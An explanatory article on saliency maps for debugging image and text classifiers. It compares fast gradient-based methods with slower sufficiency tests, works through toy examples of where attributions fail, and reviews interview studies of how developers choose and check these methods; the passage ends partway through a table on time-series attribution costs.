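# Fast saliency maps and slower sufficiency tests: choosing an explanation method for debugging neural networks

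## What a saliency map is and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its influence on one output of a trained model. The parts can be pixels in a photo or tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. The scores for a photo can be laid over it as a heat map to show which areas affect the output, and developers use them to look for mistakes. If a network labels an X-ray "pneumonia" and the heat map is brightest on a hospital's printed marker instead of the lungs, something probably went wrong in training.

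Saliency maps are quick to compute but easy to read too much into. A bright patch can mean several things, and a developer who misinterprets it may try to fix a fault that does not exist or miss a real one.

### Class scores, passes and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. If *f* is the network and *x* is the image, then *y_c* = *f*(*x*)*_c* is the logit of class *c*, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people read these as the model's confidence. With a thousand classes, the predicted label can have a confidence of 0.25 or much less.

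A forward pass is one evaluation of the network on an input. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, the rates at which an output changes as each number feeding into it changes. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, counted the arithmetic and estimated that a backward pass takes about twice as much as a forward pass for typical deep networks, within a range from one to three times. The ratio is about two because most layers need one large multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass: one for the gradients of the layer's own weights and one to carry the gradient to the layer before it. A saliency map doesn't need the weight gradients, so code that skips them takes less arithmetic than this estimate. Without that saving, a forward and a backward pass together take about as much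 arithmetic as three forward passes.

The simplest saliency map needs nothing more than that. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines it through the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel, so that pixel *i* gets the value

|∂*y_c* / ∂*x_i*|.

The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) interprets a large gradient value as marking a pixel where the smallest change has the largest effect on the class score. The gradient measures slope, so this interpretation holds only for small changes to the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the example *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂) for every input. If *w*₁ is 3 and *x*₁ is 0, the gradient gives *x*₁ a score of 3 although *x*₁ adds nothing to the output.

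Assigning such scores, by gradients or any other method, is called attribution. A gradient map is also a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's output made afterwards without changing the model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish post-hoc explanations from interpretable models, whose designers keep the decision rules simple enough to read. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but nobody has such a design for language models and many other modern networks, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

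The gradient map is a white-box method, meaning it needs the model's gradients or internal activations, not only its outputs. Developers debugging their own network have access to these, but an outside tester of a commercial model may not. Testers without access must use black-box methods, which alter the input and record how the output changes.

### Four readings of a bright patch

Suppose a saliency map highlights one region of a photo. A viewer may take this to mean that the output is sensitive to the region, so that a slight change there moves the score a lot. The viewer may instead take it to mean that the region is necessary, so that the label would change without it, or that it is sufficient, so that the region alone would produce the same label. Or the viewer may notice that a person would look at the same region, and feel reassured.

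Of these properties, a gradient measures only sensitivity. To test for necessity or sufficiency, a developer has to make large changes by masking, which means replacing part of the image, or part of the network's internal activations, with a stand-in such as zero, a blur or content from another picture. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define a region as sufficient if the label stays the same when everything else is masked, and as necessary if the label changes when the region itself is masked. Neither property follows from sensitivity. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that a pixel can have a steep gradient even when the same information is also elsewhere in the image. A pixel with a shallow gradient may still be necessary.

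The meanings of "faithful" can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. A network classifies a photo of a bird against a blue sky. It has a detector for bird shapes with output *b* and a detector for sky with output *s*, both between 0 and 1. The logit for "bird" is 10 × max(*b*, *s*), and the only other class has a fixed logit of 5. In this photo *b* is 1 and *s* is 0.9, and masking the bird or the sky reduces the corresponding output to 0.

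| Visible part of the photo | *b* | *s* | "Bird" logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and sky | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | bird |
| Bird only | 1 | 0 | 10 | bird |
| Sky only | 0 | 0.9 | 9 | bird |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | other |

The bird alone yields the label "bird", and so does the sky alone, so each is sufficient. Masking either one doesn't change the label, so neither is necessary, though masking both does change it. Because *b* is the larger reading, the logit has a slope of 10 in *b* and 0 in *s*, so the gradient map marks the bird and leaves the sky dark. A developer who concluded that the network ignores the sky would be wrong, since it would also label a photo of an empty sky "bird". If the bird were slightly out of focus, with *b* at 0.8, the map would mark the sky and leave the bird dark, even though the label and the two sufficient regions would be the same. The gradient is correct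 in both cases, but it doesn't show which regions the network can use to produce the label, which is what the developer wanted to know.

Real classifiers do this too. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched for sufficient regions in a photo of a tennis player that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had labelled "racket". Two of the regions they found contained parts of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. Another, a piece of the player's shorts, had a higher confidence of 0.25. Of 3,923 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, 3,590 had at least two sufficient regions that did not overlap.

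That figure depends heavily on what counts as preserving the decision. When Chockler and colleagues required a region to keep at least 90 percent of the original confidence, the number fell to 1,871. Using a similar 90 percent rule, but with a coarse grid of 49 squares and a different search, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports more than one explanation for about 30 percent of 5,000 images. The exact prevalence is unsettled, but even the lowest of these numbers is high enough that it is unsafe to assume an image has only one sufficient region.

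A sufficient set is a set of input parts or internal units that preserves the decision when everything else is masked. It is 1-minimal if removing any single member changes the decision. In the bird photo, {bird} and {sky} are each 1-minimal, while {bird, sky} is sufficient but not 1-minimal. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding 1-minimal sets of internal units and calls each member of such a set necessary, meaning necessary to that set. Dropping that qualifier would make the claim much stronger than the method supports. For example, the bird is necessary to {bird} but not to the photo's classification, because the sky alone also preserves the decision.

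Sufficiency also depends on what fills the masked area. Khadka and colleagues set internal units to zero, which they consider a natural way to switch a unit off, whereas no pixel colour is neutral in the same way. Trędowicz and colleagues fill the gaps with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same image, and warn that their regions are sufficient only with that filling. A sufficient region can also stop being sufficient as more of the original photo is restored. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 labels both a whole photo and a subset of its pixels "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more pixels to the subset changes the label to a young newt.

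*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives a stricter definition, under which a feature is sufficient if the output stays the same when that feature is fixed and all the others vary. It measures the degree of sufficiency by how often such variations change the output. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by "enough", but it requires trying many variations instead of one.

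### Why a map that looks right is weak evidence

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people expect the model to use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need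 the explanation.

Experiments on images support the same worry. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and has no access to the model or its training data. They also replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one block of layers after another. In the maps from two popular methods, the outline of a junco (a small songbird) remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. The outline came from the photo, so a crisp bird on a map may show only that there was a bird in the picture.

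This problem is worse in debugging, because if a network has learned to rely on the sky, a faithful map of it has to look wrong. A developer who favours the method with the most sensible-looking maps will therefore tend to choose one that conceals such faults. But an odd-looking map does not prove that the method has failed. Kelly and Chockler find sufficient sets that cover about 4 percent of the image on average. They claim only that these fragments are enough to produce the label, not that they are easier for people to interpret.

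Moshkovitz and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be verifiably consistent with the model or with the particular behaviour it targets. The gradient map of the bird photo is faithful as an account of slope, but not of which evidence could be sufficient to produce the label. Much of the disagreement over whether saliency works seems to come from not stating the target. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that faithfulness is usually necessary but never enough, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful.

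Researchers can't read a network's reasoning directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter more, then stress-testing that claim by erasing parts. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the effect of deleting the top-ranked parts. Its counterpart, sufficiency, is the effect of keeping only those parts. The map that marks the bird does well on sufficiency, since the bird alone keeps the logit at 10, but badly on comprehensiveness, since deleting the bird only lowers the logit to 9. This disagreement between two reasonable tests is a good reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter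 of degree, judged for a given model, task and kind of input.

### Bugs, and the price of a stronger claim

In this setting, a bug is a defect in the training data, the model's parameters or the test input that leads to wrong predictions or to associations that will cause them. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) classifies bugs by these three sources. Wrong labels are a defect in the training data. A coding error that resets some weights to random values is a defect in the parameters. A photo preprocessed differently from the training photos is a defect in the test input.

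The training data can also contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that data but has no real connection to the task. To create one deliberately, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97 percent accuracy in pictures that contained no animals.

Methods for sensitivity came before methods for sufficiency. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed a class-specific saliency map with a single backward pass, and by 2017 there were several refinements of the gradient, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Also in 2017, Fong and Vedaldi published a method that optimises a mask over the image. Meanwhile, logicians were studying minimal sets of features that make all the others irrelevant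 to a prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reviews this work. In 2019 Carter and colleagues built a method based on subsets of the input that suffice for a decision. In the two sufficiency methods from 2026, Khadka and colleagues adapted delta debugging, which software engineers use to cut a crashing input down to the part that causes the crash, while Trędowicz and colleagues optimise a mask by gradient descent.

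A developer with a suspicious prediction can therefore get a map within milliseconds of where the score is sensitive to small changes, or wait longer for a test of whether the highlighted evidence is sufficient for the decision. Khadka and colleagues timed both on the same images. Grad-CAM took between 0.01 and 0.04 on average and their own search between 1.5 and 1.9 (they give no unit, but only seconds are plausible), which makes the search roughly 50 to 170 times slower. In its benchmark setting, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues uses 6,000 forward and backward passes per image and takes about 49 seconds on a consumer graphics card. That wait is acceptable for one photo, but a validation set of 50,000 photos would take four weeks on a single card, compared with 20 minutes for Grad-CAM at 0.024 seconds per photo.

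## What developers use saliency for and how they check it

Developers use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, to work out why a model got a particular input wrong, to compare versions of a model, and to persuade other people that a model is sound. Most of the evidence about these uses is developers' own accounts of their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies on the broader subject of how companies try to build AI responsibly. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments.

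### From single errors to client meetings

For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners from industry and public organisations. They asked each one to imagine taking over an intern's classifier, which names the room in a photo for blind users, and to decide whether it was ready for release. Saliency maps were the only explanation method the practitioners reported using, except that one also mentioned a plot that clusters similar images.

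Most participants started from the errors. For instance, they would look through the photos and heat maps of kitchens that the model had labelled "dining room" to find a common cause. One participant described a model that recognises kitchens by their tables and ignores the sink and the stove. Another doubted that such maps are easy to judge, since a kitchen can have a table too. Even when a map is plainly wrong, developers may not know how to fix the model. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five industry developers of image models for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. One had looked at maps of a model's mistakes and found them "totally unreasonable", but still did not know what to change.

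Starting from errors also misses many shortcuts. If the test photos come from the same source as the training photos, a shortcut works on both, and the fault appears only after release. To catch it earlier, a developer has to examine correct predictions. A developer interviewed for *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) does this, looking for correct outputs that rest on uninformative parts of the input. The practice doesn't seem to be common. In the room-classifier study, three-quarters of the more experienced participants discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewers prompted them. One said there was no reason to look at the maps once accuracy reached 99.9 percent.

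Accuracy also doesn't explain why one model beats another. One developer Sun and colleagues interviewed turns to saliency when ResNet does better on one task and VGG, another image classifier design, does better on the next. A researcher in the study by Boggust and colleagues compares maps from the same model at different stages of training. These comparisons need a method whose maps change when the model does. The junco's outline was still visible after several rounds of randomising the weights, which suggests that some methods would fail here.

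Most participants in Balayn and colleagues' study also used maps to communicate about a model's performance, for example to show clients which parts of an input the model uses. People who work with language models often have the same motive. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers and classed 13 of them as wanting explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs. One data scientist spoke of the need to "reassure the clients", some of whom were afraid to adopt a model that came without explanations.

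A developer checking whether a model relies on a shortcut needs a saliency map that looks wrong when the model is wrong. This conflicts with using maps to persuade, because a nervous client is happiest with a map that looks right.

### How developers choose a method and whether they check it

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

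| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Enhancing trust | 58.8% | 20 |
| Goal | Debugging and improving the model | 52.9% | 18 |
| Type of method | Feature attribution, which includes saliency maps | 70.6% | 24 |
| Reason for choice | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Reason for choice | Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Reason for choice | Rigorous research and testing behind it | 29.4% | 10 |
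| Check of correctness | Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Check of correctness | Sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% | 13 |
| Check of correctness | Quantitative metric | 35.3% | 12 |
| Check of correctness | No evaluation, or correctness assumed | 23.5% | 8 |
| Result | Explanations helped significantly | 44.1% | 15 |
| Result | Explanations helped moderately | 32.4% | 11 |

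The sample is so small that one respondent changes a percentage by three points, and it is mostly academic, with only six respondents from industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn of selection bias, since people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The survey is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are among working developers.

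The most frequent check, comparison with expert knowledge, tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the eight people who did not evaluate correctness, five also mistook plausibility for faithfulness, assuming that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations. The other three were unsure.

Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately. Some may have been wrong about that. But even if an unverified map is sometimes wrong, it can save work by drawing a developer's attention to something that the developer then confirms in another way. The ratings alone don't show which of these happened, because nobody compared them with the faults that the respondents found or missed.

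Of the 15 language developers in Dhaini and colleagues' study, 11 said that their current methods were not sufficient for their goals. This is less favourable than the survey's result but compatible with it, since a method can help without being sufficient. Eight of the 15 had used SHAP, seven LIME and six a gradient method. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs, using the simple model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that here means the average change in the output when that feature joins different combinations of the others. In their standard forms, both are black-box methods rather than gradient methods. They usually need many forward passes, and because they involve random sampling, two runs on the same input can give noticeably different scores.

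The eight people in Boggust and colleagues' study who had used saliency before gave much the same reasons for their choices as the survey respondents. All eight had picked methods that were popular in earlier work, and they rarely considered how the algorithms differ. Boggust and colleagues propose saliency cards as a remedy. A card is a short summary of one method, in a standard layout, that covers ten attributes:

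- Five describe how the method works: whether it gives the same map every time, how far the result depends on settings, how much access to the model it needs, how much computation it takes, and how directly a score can be put into words.
- Three report tests of whether the map changes when it should, in response to the input, the class in question or the model itself.
- Two concern the viewer: whether the map marks only a few features, and whether the parts that stand out to the eye are the ones with high scores.

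A saliency method's settings can greatly affect its results. Integrated Gradients, for example, compares an image with a reference image that the user chooses, often an all-black one. Black pixels in an X-ray can mark a fracture, but with a black reference the method would rate them as unimportant.

Users of the cards decide for themselves which attributes matter, because users disagree. One computational biologist wanted maps with few marked features, since colleagues had to read them over long protein sequences. A developer of saliency methods wanted more features marked, and worried that a map limited to the features needed for the prediction might leave out a shortcut. 1-minimal sets can have this problem. In the invented bird photo, {bird} is a correct 1-minimal set, but it omits the sky, which is also enough on its own for the network's prediction.

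For debugging, the attributes to read first are probably how a method responds to changes in the model and how much computation it needs, since a search for shortcuts may require thousands of maps. None of the methods that Boggust and colleagues surveyed both needed little computation and worked without access to the model's internals. A card is only as good as the tests behind it, and researchers have tested the sufficient-subset method of Carter and colleagues far less than Integrated Gradients. Using the cards, the interviewees could pick a suitable method in a few minutes, but the study did not measure whether they then found more bugs.

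### Searching for planted faults

In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked participants to use LIME and SHAP to investigate whether a model of California house prices was working as intended. Each participant saw one version with the original data and one with two faults that Weber had planted, so the correct answers were known. For the first fault, Weber replaced the median income figure for a quarter of the areas whose median house value was above 200,000 dollars. For the second, Weber swapped the column names of longitude, one of the most important features, and number of households, one of the least important.

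Of the 21 participants, two found one of the faults with SHAP and one found a fault with LIME. Yet they rated their understanding of the model, the plausibility of the explanations and their confidence in the model highly. (Weber reports these ratings only as overall results, so they seem to include the sessions with clean data.)

The swapped names show that an accurate explanation may not be enough on its own. After the swap, latitude scored as very important and longitude as hardly important, which makes little sense for a location. The scores reflected the model correctly, but a participant had to notice the oddity and ask what could have caused it.

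The study's participants and design limit how far this result generalises. Fourteen of the participants were computer science students and only five were professional developers or data scientists. The data was a table of numbers, not images or text, and neither LIME nor SHAP is a gradient method, so the study provides little evidence about how often a gradient map would reveal a fault in an image classifier. Weber compared the two tools with each other and not with unaided work, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped a little, did nothing or made the work harder. Still, the result is a direct reason not to treat a developer's confidence as a measure of how well a debugging tool works. Other researchers have planted bugs in the models themselves, including Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, who ran a study with 54 people.

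### Suspicions, tidy pictures and proof

In a separate survey of 17 people, Weber found that half of the experienced developers saw at least some benefit from LIME and SHAP for finding faults, while the less experienced ranged from uncertain to sceptical. Weber suggests that experienced developers already know what they are looking for and use the tools to confirm it. Checking a good suspicion this way can be sensible, but developers can find some support for almost any suspicion in a map with several bright patches, and may then stop investigating.

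Only three of the 18 practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study tested their suspicions on altered or specially selected images. One of them, who suspected that a model associated white surfaces with kitchens, would mask everything that was not white and see whether the probability of "kitchen" rose. This rough sufficiency test takes a few forward passes. Most of the others immediately tried a correction, such as adding photos and retraining, and looked for an improvement. Retraining takes far more computation, and a better score afterwards doesn't show that the suspicion was right, because extra data can help for other reasons.

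The choice of which maps to look at can also mislead developers. One developer told Sun and colleagues that arguing about a model from its maps is often "cherry picking", because a few examples cannot show whether a pattern is real or noise. Another, whose classifier has more than 4,000 classes, can examine only a few major ones. A third would like to see the map for every image but usually settles for some of the misclassified ones. A faster saliency method would do little to help, because developers spend the time mostly on writing code to lay out the maps and on looking at them.

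A tidy map is especially tempting to a developer who has no time to look at many. Adebayo and colleagues note that visual appeal has often guided the design of saliency methods, and they consider methods that fail their randomization tests unfit for debugging. Developers can run such tests, but the people they show the maps to usually can't. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who use explanations in their work. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none said they understood those of any other method, although 12 had used gradient methods. Twenty-four disliked having no indication of how accurate an explanation was.

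An audience like this can easily mistake a diagnostic aid for proof. Suppose a developer shows a hospital ten X-rays in which the heat map is brightest on the lungs. If the method is sound, the maps are evidence that the score was sensitive to the lungs in those ten images. They don't establish that the model ignored the printed marker, even in those ten, though the hospital may well conclude that it ignores the marker in general. Similarly, the sky was dark in the heat map of the bird photo, but that did not mean the network made no use of it.

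## Computing a cheap map: methods, cost and where the arithmetic fails

A dark patch like the sky's can come from how a method computes its scores, and every common method can give a score of zero to evidence that the output depends on. The formulas are short enough to work through by hand on a small example, which makes it easier to see when a fast map will be wrong and whether a slower one would do better.

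### Maps from a single backward pass

A plain gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass from a class logit. A colour photo has three numbers per pixel, so the code merges each pixel's three gradients into one score, for instance by keeping the largest absolute value.

Differentiating the softmax confidence instead of the logit gives a different map. The derivative of a confidence *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so the gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain. The confidence also depends on the other logits, so a pixel can score highly just because it lowers a rival class's logit.

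Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the value of its input, at no extra cost:

*x_i* × ∂*y_c* / ∂*x_i*.

In the linear example *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, this product is exactly what each input adds to the output, so an input of zero no longer gets a score of 3. But every input whose value is zero now gets a score of zero, however much the network depends on it. Preprocessing determines which inputs are zero. The image models that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested typically take pixel values between −1 and 1, so mid-grey is zero and the mid-grey parts of a photo would disappear from the map.

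Constants inside the network cause another distortion. If the output is max(0, *x* − 10) and *x* is 11, the output and its slope are both 1, but input times gradient gives *x* an attribution of 11. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes this problem. Its method, DeepLIFT, avoids it by explaining the difference between the output and the output for a chosen reference input.

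Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each record where one learned pattern occurs. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes it, the method runs the backward pass from the logit only as far as the last convolutional layer. The average gradient over all positions of feature map *A^k* gives that map a weight *α_k*, and the heat map is

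max(0, Σ_k *α_k* *A^k*).

A position is bright if it contains patterns that raise the class score, and the map leaves out evidence against the class. The code then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In VGG the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on a photo 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A small shortcut such as a thin watermark therefore blurs into its surroundings. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its patterns are closer to edges and textures than to whole objects, so the map is less specific to the class.

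Grad-CAM also relies on each cell in the last grid still corresponding to the same place in the photo. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, shows this failing in a transformer, EfficientViT. Its attention layers had spread out the information in the last grid, so Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong places. No family of methods worked on all eight networks.

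Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a rule for redistributing relevance. It starts with the logit as the total relevance and propagates it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, so if one input added 3 to a unit and another added 1, the first receives three-quarters of that unit's relevance. LRP takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass.

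For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as input times gradient, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues note. Other LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions differently, and some produce maps that barely depend on the weights in the network's upper layers. The result can also depend on how the network is implemented. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input.

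### Maps that average many gradients

A plain gradient map of a photo usually looks grainy, with high and low scores on neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by adding random noise to the image *N* times and averaging the gradients of the noisy copies:

(1/*N*) Σ_k ∂*y_c*(*x* + *n_k*) / ∂*x_i*.

Averaging the gradients of *N* noisy copies of an image takes *N* forward and *N* backward passes. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports little visible change beyond 50 copies, and generally good maps with noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, though the best level varies between images. The evidence for these settings is that the maps look tidy, which doesn't establish that they are faithful to the network. Weak noise leaves the map close to the plain gradient, while stronger noise averages over images that look less like the original.

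Averaging over more noisy copies does not remove all of the noise from a SmoothGrad map. The noise added to the input pushes some pixels outside the valid range, darker than black or brighter than white, where the network has had no training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that up to 12.6 percent of values fall outside this range and attributes the remaining noise in the maps to them.

Integrated Gradients (IG) averages gradients along a path instead. The developer chooses a baseline *x′*, an input that represents missing evidence, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The score of input *i* is

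(*x_i* − *x′_i*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x_i* d*α*.

In practice the code replaces the integral with the average gradient at *m* points on the path, which takes *m* forward and *m* backward passes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced IG, shows that the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property called completeness.

The choice of baseline can change the map greatly. With a black baseline, the path runs through darkened copies of the photo and every black pixel gets a score of zero, which causes the problem with fractures in X-rays. With a grey baseline, grey pixels score zero instead. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used a black baseline for IG but acknowledged that the choice is controversial. They also tested Expected Gradients, a variant that averages over many baselines, using 200 training images as the baselines. For text, the usual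 baseline is an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) of all zeros.

The number of steps affects only how accurately the code computes the integral. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide, gives the original recommendation as 20 to 300 steps, and recent comparisons often use 200. Completeness provides a quick check. If the scores do not add up to the difference between the two outputs, the average needs more steps or better-placed ones.

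### Two inputs, either of which is enough

Suppose a network's score is min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), and both inputs equal 1. The inputs add up to 2, but the score is capped at 1, so a slight change in either input doesn't affect it. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both products of input and gradient.

Larger changes to the input do not necessarily help. One-at-a-time occlusion masks a single part of the input, reruns the network and records how far the score falls. Setting either *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone to 0 leaves a sum of 1 and a score of 1, so occlusion also assigns zero to both inputs, although masking them together lowers the score from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad fails too at its usual settings. If the inputs range from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 15 percent of that range, the sum falls below 1, where the gradient is not zero, in only about one noisy copy in 800,000.

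A score that has stopped responding to further evidence is saturated. IG copes with saturation because its path passes through weaker inputs, for which the score was still rising. Here are four steps from a baseline of (0, 0), with the gradient taken at the midpoint of each:

| *α* | *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Sum | Score | Gradient for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
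| 5/8 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, and each input has moved by 1 from the baseline, so each gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output, as completeness requires.

Using the midpoint of each step matters here. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) writes the sum with the gradient at the end of each step, so four steps use *α* = 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The score has a kink at 1/2 and no single slope, so the result depends on the slope the software uses there. If it uses 0, each input gets 0.25, and the total of 0.5 reveals the error.

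Even correct IG scores do not identify the sufficient sets. Either input alone keeps the score at 1, so {*x*₁} and {*x*₂} are both 1-minimal. If the score is instead the plain average, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, it is still 1 when both inputs are present, and IG again gives 0.5 to each, but either input alone gives a score of only 0.5. The same IG scores therefore fit both a network that needs only one of the inputs and a network that needs both, because IG divides up the change in the output without measuring what each input would do alone.

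IG can also assign zero attribution to an input that is sufficient on its own. In the invented bird photo, the logit is 10 × max(*b*, *s*), and the bird detector *b* stays larger than the sky detector *s* along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9). The gradient is therefore always 10 for the bird and 0 for the sky. IG attributes 10 to the bird and 0 to the sky, even though the sky alone produces the label "bird". Completeness still holds exactly, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

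Real networks contain many small versions of both examples, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) works through some of them. A ReLU unit with a negative input passes back no gradient, even if the input is only just below zero and the pattern the unit detects is part of the object. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values and passes the whole gradient back to it, so a value that is almost as large gets none. A tiny change to the photo can reverse the order of these two values and so change the map.

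DeepLIFT handles the saturated score with less computation than IG. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the sum rises by 2 and the score by 1, so its simplest rule multiplies each input's change by one-half. This gives 0.5 and 0.5 again, and takes one forward pass on the reference, one on the input and one modified backward pass. These values also don't show that either input alone would have been enough.

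### What the extra passes buy

The rough compute estimates below are for typical settings and assume that a forward and a backward pass together take about as much compute as three forward passes. The growth rates match those in the survey of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

| Method | Passes | Example setting | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | none | 3 |
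| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | last convolutional layer | 1 to 3 |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | basic rule | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | *N* forward, *N* backward | 50 noisy copies | 150 |
| IG | *m* forward, *m* backward | 200 steps | 600 |
| Occlusion | 1 forward, plus 1 per patch | 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 197 |

Running time also depends on whether a graphics card can process several inputs at once. The points on IG's straight path are known in advance, so they can be processed in batches. Guided IG, a variant, uses the gradient at each point to choose the next one, so it has to go one step at a time. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) timed Guided IG at 31.7 milliseconds per step and another variant, which works in batches, at 1.9 milliseconds. Adaptive paths can also be long. In a comparison by *Spectral Integrated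 Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), one such method, SAMP, averaged 2,040 steps and about 12 seconds per image.

The extra computation may or may not make a map more faithful. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both computation and faithfulness in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*. Their networks use the previous 96 readings from a set of sensors to forecast the next 96, and the attribution methods score the past readings. The formulas are the same as those used for image classification.

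Zheng and colleagues measure an explanation's running time in forward-equivalent passes, or multiples of the time one forward pass takes. On hourly readings from power equipment, the plain gradient took about 2.5, occlusion 46, IG with 32 steps 91, and TIMING 148. TIMING is a version of IG that holds random stretches of the series at their true values along the path.

The faithfulness test uses the highest-ranked 14 to 20 percent of the readings. Comprehensiveness is how far the forecast moves when those readings are deleted, and sufficiency is how far it moves when only those readings are kept. The fidelity score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, after scaling both. Random rankings score between −0.55 and −0.68.

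| Method | Cost on hourly data | Power equipment, hourly | Power equipment, every 15 minutes | Weather station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 46 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| IG | 91 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
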